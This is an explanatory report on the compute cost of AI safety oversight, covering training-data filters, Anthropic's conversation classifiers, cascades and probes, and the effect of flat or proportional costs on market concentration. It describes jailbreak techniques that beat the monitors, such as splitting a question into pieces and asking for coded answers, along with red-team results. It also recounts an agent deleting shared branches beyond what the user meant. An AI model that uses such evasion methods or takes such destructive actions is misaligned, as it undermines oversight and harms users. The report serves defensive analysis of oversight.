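# The compute cost of using AI models to oversee AI, and its effect on market concentration

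## What is model-based oversight, and how is its cost counted?

Model-based oversight is the use of an AI model to check another AI model or the material used to make one. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on computers. These models can also give a user instructions for an attack or delete files that nobody wanted deleted, so developers run a monitor alongside them. The monitor may be a language model as large as the one it checks (the guarded model), or a small classifier that only sorts cases into harmful and harmless. Both kinds use computing power, which costs money. If this cost burdens small developers more than large ones, a rule requiring every developer to run monitors could leave the market to a few rich firms.

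### Three places where a model checks a model

The earliest check takes place before the guarded model is trained. A developer gathers web pages, books and computer code as training data, and a monitor checks each document to filter out dangerous material. For example, it keeps a page on how vaccines work but removes a laboratory protocol for growing a dangerous virus. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with roughly four tokens to every three English words. A training set of a trillion tokens is modest by current standards, but a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 25,000 years to read it.

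Once the model is in use, monitors check what people ask and what the model answers. A company's security staff might ask a chatbot to look for weak points in the company's network, but so might a thief. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that harmful requests about hacking look very much like common defensive ones, so a monitor that blocks attackers can easily block defenders too.

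A trained person might judge such cases well, but there are far too many of them. In mid-2025 people sent OpenAI's ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, about 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each message would finish 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so OpenAI would have needed about 870,000 reviewers on duty every day. Usage has grown since then, and OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion active users for July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Google's API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, up 40% in three months, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Reading all of that as it arrived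 would take nearly 100 million people.

Most of this text is probably unremarkable. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted a sample of conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them. A monitor that reads everything therefore uses most of its computation on harmless text, and the computation it needs grows with the volume of traffic, even when misuse is rare.

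Agents need a different check because the harm lies in what they do. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files or using other software. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the monitor in its coding agent, describes a case in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic designed the monitor to stop a command like this before it runs, because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

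Here a person is often already at the keyboard and could approve each action, but may not pay enough attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company swapped one request in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a prepared environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so the gap may be narrower among engineers guarding their own systems. But anyone who clicks "approve" all day would probably also get worse over a session.

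### Tokens, parameters and FLOPs

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation (FLOP), so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs for every token it reads or writes.

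Training takes about three times as much per token. After each forward pass through the network, the computer makes a backward pass to find out how to change the parameters so that the model's error shrinks. This involves two calculations, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values inside the network. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains that each of these takes about as much work as the forward pass. Two FLOPs become six, and the two standard approximations are:

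- running a model: 2 × parameters FLOPs per token
- training a model: 6 × parameters × training tokens FLOPs in total

Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Both formulas come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), and researchers still use them. For example, *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, uses the same factors of 2 and 6 in its estimates.

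*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes the training formula as suited to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these, *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts only the parameters active for a given token. Such a model can take up a lot of storage but need fairly little compute to run, so a comparison between a monitor and the model it guards should use active parameters.

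The compute per token also depends on the length of the text, because the model relates each token to the others. The short formulas leave this out. By Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, for a network of the usual proportions, it adds n/(12d) times the compute that the short formulas count, where n is the number of tokens in the text and d is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. With a width of 10,000, the omitted compute is under 2% of the counted compute for a text of 2,000 tokens, but equal to it at 120,000 tokens, a length that an agent's record of its work can reach. Small models are narrower, so on very long texts a small monitor needs somewhat more compute, relative to the guarded model, than its parameter count suggests.

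Now take a guarded model with 100 billion active parameters and a conversation of 1,000 tokens, question and answer together. Processing it takes 2 × 100 billion × 1,000, or 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. A monitor of the same size that reads the whole conversation needs the same again, and the computation doubles. A monitor with 10 billion parameters needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOPs, which adds a tenth. The factor of 2 cancels, and what remains is a ratio:

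extra computation ≈ (monitor's parameters × tokens it processes) ÷ (guarded model's parameters × tokens it processes)

Kramár and colleagues give the same rough figure, warning that checking every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. The token counts in the ratio can differ, however. A monitor that reads only the question does less work. One that must first read 1,000 tokens of instructions on what to flag does twice as much, unless the developer stores the processed instructions and reuses them. A monitor that reasons in writing before it decides does more still. Developers can also go far below a tenth by using probs (very small classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations) or cascades, in which a check that uses little compute passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more.

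The same calculation gives a smaller ratio when the monitor checks training data. Training the guarded model takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, while running the monitor takes only 2. Even a monitor as large as the guarded model would therefore add a third to the training compute, provided it processed no more text than the developer used for training.

### Compute overhead and what it leaves out

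Compute overhead is the extra computation that oversight needs, as a percentage of the computation without it. The equal-sized monitor above has an overhead of 100% and the smaller one 10%. Published figures usually come in this form. For example, Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) cites a fall in overhead from 23% to about 1% for the classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect violations of its policies.

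The size of such a percentage depends on which total it is measured against, because developers also use computation for training and research. If serving customers takes half of a firm's computation, a 10% overhead on serving is 5% of the total. The dollar cost of a FLOP also varies. A model can read many tokens in parallel but writes them one after another, which uses the hardware less efficiently, so developers charge more for tokens written than for tokens read. A monitor that mostly reads may therefore cost less in dollars than its FLOPs suggest.

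The figure does not include other burdens such as latency, the delay while the guarded model waits for a verdict. Anthropic narrowed its checks partly to avoid delaying routine work, letting its coding agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the main classifier. The company judged the risk small because programmers can inspect and undo such edits.

Monitors also block some harmless actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own employees, the complete check wrongly blocked 0.4%. A blocked agent usually tries another route, so the guarded model uses extra tokens that a measurement of the monitor alone would miss. In a conversation, the user gets a refusal. At the same rate, 2.5 billion messages a day would lead to 10 million wrong refusals, and a firm would need about 21,000 reviewers a day to have a person spend one minute on each.

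Automated oversight therefore has staff costs of its own, even though it replaces some staff. Srikumar and Nguyen, writing about banks and hospitals that deploy agents, point out that someone who knows the field still has to decide whether an alert is a real violation. They add the cost of keeping records of everything an agent did. Their opinion piece doesn't estimate either cost, but for a firm with few customers and a low computing bill, these costs could easily exceed that of running the monitor.

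### Fixed cost, variable cost and concentration

Monitoring conversations is a variable cost because it grows with every token the monitor processes. Whether the provider or the customer pays it is a commercial decision. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic stopped charging coding users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra tokens that its action monitor uses.

A fixed cost does not depend on how much customers use the model. Before a monitor can be used, somebody has to write its rules, collect examples, train it and measure its error rate. Anthropic's testing of its action monitor included the 1,053 paid testers, a two-week exercise in which the safety company Apollo Research planted attacks in coding sessions, and a separate evaluation by another outside firm. A developer with a thousandth of Anthropic's customers would need as many testers to measure the same thing with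 the same precision. Screening training data is also a fixed cost in this sense, because it depends on the size of the data set and not on how many people later use the model. It is still higher for developers who train on more data.

To tell whether either kind of cost changes the structure of a market, we can look at market shares, which economists commonly summarize with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of sales. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20%, which produce an index of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of very many small firms. In the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, ten equal firms have an index of 1,000, which rises to 1,200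 when two of them merge. Because squaring gives large firms extra weight, the index also rises when customers move from small firms to large ones, even if the number of firms stays the same.

American competition authorities regard a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In such a market, they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points harms competition. The previous guidelines set these thresholds at 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The thresholds are for judging mergers, but the index works equally well when a firm closes. If one of the 20% firms in the Justice Department's example closed and its customers moved in equal numbers to the two largest firms, the shares would be 40%, 40% and 20%, and the index would be 3,600.

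The hard part of measuring market concentration in AI is defining the market, because chatbot subscriptions, API access and coding agents may have different leaders. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may also serve many people without producing any sales for their makers, so a revenue-based index can overstate how concentrated use is.

The effect of oversight on competition depends above all on the form its cost takes. Compare a requirement that costs every firm 1% of its computation with one that costs every firm $10 million a year, for three imaginary developers:

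| Yearly spending on computation | Cost of a 1% overhead | $10 million as a share of that spending |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | 0.1% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 2% |
| $20 million | $200,000 | 50% |

The 1% requirement would cost the three developers a little over $105 million in total, far more than the $30 million for the flat charge. But it raises everyone's computing costs by the same proportion, so it gives none of them much of an advantage over the others. The flat charge is trivial for the largest developer but would raise the smallest developer's computing costs by 50%. The smallest might well leave the market, run a weaker check or buy the monitor from someone else.

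## What does it cost to screen training data?

Most published accounts of how developers screen training data omit the compute cost, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) breaks it down by task. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters each and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon.

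### How the *Deep Ignorance* filter works

The filter is a cascade that starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "phage library". To compile the list, O'Brien and colleagues gave about 15,000 scientific papers on sensitive topics to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and had it pick out terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. They then dropped terms that were also common in papers on general biology.

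A program searches every document for these terms on ordinary processors, without needing AI chips. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training set. This clears 91.58% of the 410 million documents for pretraining, the long main stage of training, and 90.64% of the documents for a shorter final stage that used more scientific text.

The remaining documents go to ModernBERT-Large, a model with 395 million parameters that the team had trained to recognize dangerous biology from 198,184 labelled examples. It scores each document between 0 and 1, and the team removed everything above 0.0105. They chose this low threshold because they would rather lose harmless documents than let harmful ones through. In the final stage of training, the classifier removed about 5% of all documents, roughly half of those the term list had passed on to it.

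The team then tested the models on questions about sensitive biology. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the filtered one 35.3%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 25.7%, close to guessing. The filtered model averaged slightly higher on four general tests, 57.4% against 56.1%, so the filter did not visibly hurt performance there.

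Filtered models also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of scientific papers covering the missing biology. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it further. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in a prompt. A developer whose model can search the web would therefore also need to pay for monitors on the model in use.

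### The filter's share of training compute

O'Brien and colleagues estimate the cost at 0.83% of the FLOPs for training. We can check this with the standard approximations for running and training a model. A filter with n parameters that reads a share f of D training tokens needs 2 × n × f × D FLOPs, and training a model with N parameters on all D tokens takes 6 × N × D. Dividing one by the other gives:

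filter's share of training compute ≈ n × f ÷ (3 × N)

The amount of data cancels out because screening compute and training compute both grow in proportion to it. In this pipeline, n is 395 million and N is 6.86 billion. If the documents that reach the classifier are of average length, f is about 0.085 and the formula gives 0.16%, a fifth of the reported figure.

Most of the gap is the cost of making the filter, which the formula leaves out:

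| Job | FLOPs | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from Llama 3.3 70B (its judgements serve as labels) | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Writing synthetic documents for the classifier to learn from | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Filtering the pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
| Filtering the data for the final stage | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
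| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

Running the filter accounts for about 0.25%, more than the expected 0.16%. The real gap is a little larger, because the team's training runs took about 8.3 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6. To save memory, the team discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them later. With 8.3 in the formula, the expected share drops to 0.12%, about half the share reported for filtering.

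O'Brien and colleagues do not explain this remainder. One likely reason is that the formula uses the share of tokens, while they report the share of documents. A long document is more likely to contain two of the listed terms. The numbers would fit if the classifier read about 18% of the tokens, which would mean the documents it received were about twice as long as average.

The filter took much more chip time than its FLOPs suggest. The full filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. One training run took 15,632 chip-hours, so filtering added 18% to its chip time. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the filtering would cost about $8,600 and the training about $47,000.

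During training, each chip carried out 558 trillion FLOPs a second. Dividing the FLOPs of the two filtering jobs by their 2,880 chip-hours gives only about 7 trillion a second per chip. The chips were probably idle for much of the filtering, perhaps while ordinary processors searched for the listed terms.

Other teams have scored training data faster. The makers of *FineWeb-Edu*, a public collection of educational web pages, used a small classifier to score 15 trillion tokens in 6,000 H100-hours (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). That is 2.5 billion tokens per chip-hour, about 13 times the rate in *Deep Ignorance*. At that speed, the 550 billion tokens of *Deep Ignorance* would have taken 220 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the training time.

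FLOPs and chip-hours don't include the expert work of producing the labels. O'Brien and colleagues took their labelled papers from WMDP, a public set of data and test questions on knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. In the conference version of their paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) cite a cost of more than $200,000 for making the WMDP datasets and tests, over twenty times the assumed price of the filtering run. A developer who wanted to filter out a topic with no public data would have to pay for similar work itself, whatever the price.

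### The same filter for smaller and larger models

The filter's share falls as the trained model grows, because that model's size is in the denominator. The table shows this share for three hypothetical models, using the 395-million-parameter classifier. The last column adds the compute that O'Brien and colleagues spent on making the filter, on the assumption that each developer trains on 550 billion tokens.

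| Size of trained model | Classifier reads all data | Classifier reads 8.5% of data | Making the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 13% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 70 billion | 0.19% | 0.016% | 0.08% |
| 400 billion | 0.033% | 0.003% | 0.014% |

Screening takes up 400 times as large a share of the smallest developer's compute as of the largest developer's. Using a term list greatly reduces the smallest developer's share, but making the filter then accounts for most of the compute it spends on screening. Developers of large models usually train on far more than 550 billion tokens, so their figures in the last column would be even smaller.

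These costs are small in dollars, though, and any firm that can afford to train a model can afford this filter. If the classifier ran as efficiently as the training did in *Deep Ignorance*, processing all 550 billion tokens would take about 216 chip-hours, or $650 at $3 an hour. That is 13% of the smallest developer's training cost only because its whole training run would cost about $5,000.

A large developer could instead use its advantage to run a bigger filter. If a developer uses 1% of its training compute to screen all its training data, the filter can have 3% as many parameters as the trained model. That allows 12 billion parameters for a 400-billion-parameter model, but only 30 million for a one-billion-parameter model. Whether this gives large developers safer models depends on how much better a bigger filter is at screening.

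### Why developers use small filters

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that took the least compute counted dangerous names from a list. Another, fastText, scored documents by their words and pairs of words. Two methods measured whether a model trained on harmful text predicted a document better than an ordinary model did. The last two followed written rules about what counts as harmful. One put the rules in the prompt of a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other used a much smaller model that the team had trained on labelled examples.

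The team compared most of these methods by their F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the small trained model at 0.94. Sonnet would have been too expensive to run on the entire training set, so the team used the small model.

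They also combined the two in a two-step filter. To their surprise, the model trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's high F1 score was misleading because they had measured it on documents written by a language model, which differ from real web pages. In this case, the more expensive filter might have been a waste of money even for a company that could afford it.

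When the small model alone screened the data, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filtering removed a third of the trained model's above-chance accuracy. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, science, code or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisier. The safety gain is modest, and they do not publish what the filtering cost.

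*Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) shows how much compute a small model can save. Essential AI wanted to label 23.6 billion web documents, about 24 trillion tokens, by subject, quality and other features. A model with 32 billion parameters labelled 1.4 documents a second on each chip, so the whole collection would have taken about 4.7 million chip-hours. A model with half a billion parameters, trained to imitate the large one, labelled 70 a second on each chip and finished in about 90,000 chip-hours. Its labels agreed with those of two leading models almost as often as the large model's did.

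Little of this speedup came from the model's smaller size. The small model had 64 times fewer parameters, but it was only 3.6 times as fast as the large one when both received the same instructions and wrote equally long answers. Shortening the answers from 791 tokens to 51 increased its speed by a further factor of 10, and leaving out the instructions increased it by another factor of 1.4. A small developer can make both changes as easily as a large one.

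Most developers cannot afford to pay a provider to label all their training data with a large model. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) estimated that labelling all of *FineWeb-Edu* with Google's Gemini Flash, to select text suitable for elementary school, would cost about $46 million. Instead, they had a large model label a sample and trained two classifiers on those labels. They ran a fastText classifier first, then used a ModernBERT classifier, which cost 50 times as much to run, to check only part of the data.

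Large monitors are more practical for fine-tuning data, the much smaller set of examples that teaches a trained model how to respond. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a classifier, based on a 32-billion-parameter model, that labelled all the fine-tuning data for the Apertus models.

Small filters suited to the task can also beat larger ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used filters to identify medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. ModernBERT-Large reached an F1 score of 0.812 on their test data. A pair of models with 122 million parameters in total, trained from scratch on educational web pages, reached 0.880. By the formula, running the pair takes less than a third of the compute needed to run ModernBERT-Large. Adding medical articles to the training data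 and making the models nearly four times as large raised the score only to 0.894. If the same holds for dangerous topics, a developer with a hundred times the budget gets a filter that is only slightly better.

### Sharing a pass with quality filtering

Developers already run classifiers over web text to remove spam, advertisements and badly written pages. They can save money by doing this first and checking only what is left for dangerous content. The *FineWeb-Edu* classifier kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, so a safety filter placed after it would process less than a tenth of the text. O'Brien and colleagues also benefited from earlier filtering, because their web pages came from DCLM, a public dataset whose makers had kept only the top 10% by quality.

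A developer can also have one model do both jobs. Essential AI's small model wrote labels for twelve categories in about 51 tokens, or roughly four per category. A thirteenth label for dangerous content would therefore lengthen the output by less than a tenth, and the model would not have to read the documents again. The alternative is to train a separate classifier for each label. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), on a collection of medical web text, puts this training at only 4 to 7 chip-hours per classifier. A combined classifier therefore saves compute mainly by going through the data once instead of several times.

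In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon (2026) turned each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and stored the embedding. A classifier with 73 million parameters then assigned 14 labels from the embedding alone, 50 times as fast as a half-billion-parameter model that read the text.

This shortcut is riskier when filtering for safety than for quality. The embeddings covered only the first 512 tokens of each document. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points on the label for whether a page will soon be out of date, which those tokens are enough to show, but by 17.4 points on one label for the type of document, which depends more on the full text. A dangerous laboratory protocol may well come after several pages of harmless introduction, and a filter that stops at 512 tokens would miss it.

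Mistakes also matter less in a quality filter. The *FineWeb-Edu* classifier had an F1 score of 0.82, which is good enough when an error only means that a dull page stays in or a useful one drops out. A filter that favours educational text will also favour scientific papers, including dangerous ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* removed 0.94% of documents from the general web data but 2.02% from the more scientific data for the final stage. A shared pass can therefore do the first sorting with little compute, but a developer worried about weapons would probably still want a specialized classifier for the suspicious documents.

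Some developers so far screen their training data only with general filters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering for personal data and sexual content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training runs.

### Losing useful data

Every filter also removes harmless text. If O'Brien and colleagues had used only their term list, they would have lost 8.4% of their pretraining documents, and a larger share of the tokens if those documents were longer than average. In a test set, the list flagged 98% of the sensitive documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. That share would be lower in ordinary web data, because sensitive documents are much rarer there than in the test set, where they made up over a third of the documents.

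The classifier is meant to keep harmless documents like these in the training data. Models trained on data filtered with the term list alone averaged 55.5% on the four general tests, compared with 57.4% when the classifier reviewed the flagged documents in both stages of training. Much of this difference comes from a single test, so it is weak evidence that removing the harmless text lowered scores. Still, it suggests that the classifier is worth the quarter of a percent of training compute it uses.

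A stricter filter loses far more text. Li and colleagues wanted to be certain that nothing too advanced would get through, and their filter rejected about 65% of the elementary school texts they tested it on. This loss was acceptable because they still had plenty of web pages. Developers with enough text can make up for what they remove. Chen and colleagues drew replacements from a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of their remaining data. Developers may have no replacements for text in a language or subject that has little text online.

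Rathi and Radford's solution is to remove only the unwanted words. Their classifier checks each token, and a placeholder replaces the flagged tokens during training. A news report with two sentences about a disease can stay in the data without those sentences. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than removing entire documents did.

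It was also more thorough. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The experiments used small models and medical knowledge, so they don't prove that the method would work as well for knowledge about weapons in a model hundreds of times larger. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

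### Filtering again when the policy changes

A developer that has stored each document's score can make its filter stricter by choosing a new threshold, without running the classifier again. Stored labels help in the same way. According to Essential AI, a researcher can write a query that selects, say, all the chemistry pages in its collection in under 15 minutes. The company has published the labels, so others can reuse them.

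Screening for a new topic costs more, because the developer needs new examples, a new classifier and usually another pass through the data. Because Varshney and colleagues had stored embeddings, they could score and evaluate new filters within hours instead of days. This speed may matter more than the saving on the first pass for developers who must respond to frequent rule changes.

A new filter doesn't change a model that has already learned from the old data. To reliably remove the knowledge the filter targets, the developer would have to retrain the model. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data, retraining would take about 18 million chip-hours at the efficiency of *Deep Ignorance*, or $54 million at $3 per chip-hour. Running the 395-million-parameter classifier over the same data would cost about $18,000.

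Some methods use less compute by trying to make a finished model forget material, but their effects are easier to undo. Rathi and Radford compared one of these methods with their own filter by training both models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. The model that had been made to forget needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the one trained on data with the medical tokens removed.

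Relaxing a policy is easier than tightening one, because the developer can train the filtered model on the text that was removed. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient, and suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and one also trained on the removed text to trusted users, such as medical researchers. When a policy becomes stricter, most developers will probably apply it to their next model and rely on monitors to check how people use the current one.

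## What does it cost to check what users ask and models answer?

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get around this training with jailbreaks, which include very long prompts, stories in which the model plays a villain, and requests written in code. A monitor that reads the conversation can stop many of them. Anthropic has published details of two generations of such a system that explain why the overhead fell from 23% to about 1%, as mentioned earlier.

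### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the model's answer. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. It allowed recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic's model, Claude, then helped write many example prompts and answers for each kind. The team translated these into other languages and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. It also added harmless questions from a contractor so the classifiers would learn what to let through.

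All this was a fixed cost. The variable cost came from running both classifiers on every conversation, which added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model alone. For a developer that spends $100 million a year on serving customers, the classifiers would add $23.7 million.

Anthropic tested the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The share that worked fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The share of harmless requests that the model refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

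A fixed list of prompts can miss attacks that people would invent, so Anthropic also paid red-teamers, who try to break systems to test them, to attack an early prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all or most of a set of forbidden questions. They found none, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computation to be practical.

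In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week. Four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. They had an advantage over real criminals because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have updated them after the first successful attack.

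### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further attacks exposed a weakness in monitoring questions and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attackers broke a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces and had the model put them together. Others got the model to answer in coded language, which looked innocent to a monitor that checked only the answer.

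These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. An attacker therefore gets worse advice than an honest user would. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces the model's capability less.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together while the guarded model is still writing. The team used its existing input classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. It stores its earlier work, so it does not have to reread the whole conversation each time the answer grows. But it replaced an even smaller monitor that had read only the answers, and the new system needed 50% more computation than the input classifier and that monitor had together. Since the old system's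 overhead was 23.7%, the new one's would be about 36%.

Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such attacks on the old pair of classifiers in 695,000 queries and two on the exchange classifier in 226,000, or about half as many per query. The only universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four against the old pair.

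### The arithmetic of a cascade

To reduce the cost, Anthropic turned to a cascade, the same arrangement as in the *Deep Ignorance* filter. If the cheap check costs c₁ per conversation, the expensive one costs c₂, and the escalation rate (the share of conversations passed on) is p, then:

average cost per conversation = c₁ + p × c₂

Anthropic built its first cascade from two exchange classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other on an internal model about a third of its size. The smaller classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. If compute is proportional to model size, the cascade used about 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43, times as much compute as running the larger classifier on everything. It would save compute at any escalation rate below two-thirds.

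The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, or 77% of the compute. Even if it escalated nothing, total compute would fall by only 23%. To save much more, Anthropic needed an initial check that used less compute.

This check can produce many false positives without causing refusals, because a harmless conversation that it flags goes to the larger classifier. Missed attacks matter more, since they never reach the larger classifier. If each classifier caught 95% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, the cascade would catch only about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had on record.

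The new system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but the cascade accounts for only part of that reduction. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the newer large classifier, with better engineering around it, would have cut computation by a factor of three on its own. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None was universal. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

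### Why a probe is nearly free

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The computer normally discards most of them after use. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the conversation is harmful.

A probe takes very little arithmetic because it reuses the guarded model's own processing of the text. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the guarded model has 27 billion parameters and 46 layers, each producing 4,096 activations per token. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or about 377,000 FLOPs per token. The guarded model itself needs about 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion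 FLOPs per token, over 20,000 times as many as the probe.

Training a good probe is harder. Each training conversation has one label, but the probe has to give a score after every token. A dangerous answer may begin harmlessly, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag that beginning. The team therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and, in training, gave the most weight to the places where the probe's scores for harm were highest. More attacks got through when they left out either step.

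They tested the finished probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming. It let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier from the cascade and almost as few as the larger one. This was a better result than in an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

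However, the new probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, so it works well as an initial check but poorly as the final one. In the system that Anthropic now considers ready for general use, the probe checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

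Anthropic tried this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The larger classifier therefore processed about 110 conversations for each one the system would have blocked.

### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems as follows:

| System | Computation relative to the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
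|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The cascade formula explains the last figure for computation. In the cascade of two classifiers, the larger classifier used 23% of the 27.8, or 6.4, to read a tenth of the traffic, so running it on all traffic would use about 64. With the probe in front, it reads 5.5% of traffic, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5. The larger classifier therefore accounts for all of the reported compute, and the probe's share is too small to show.

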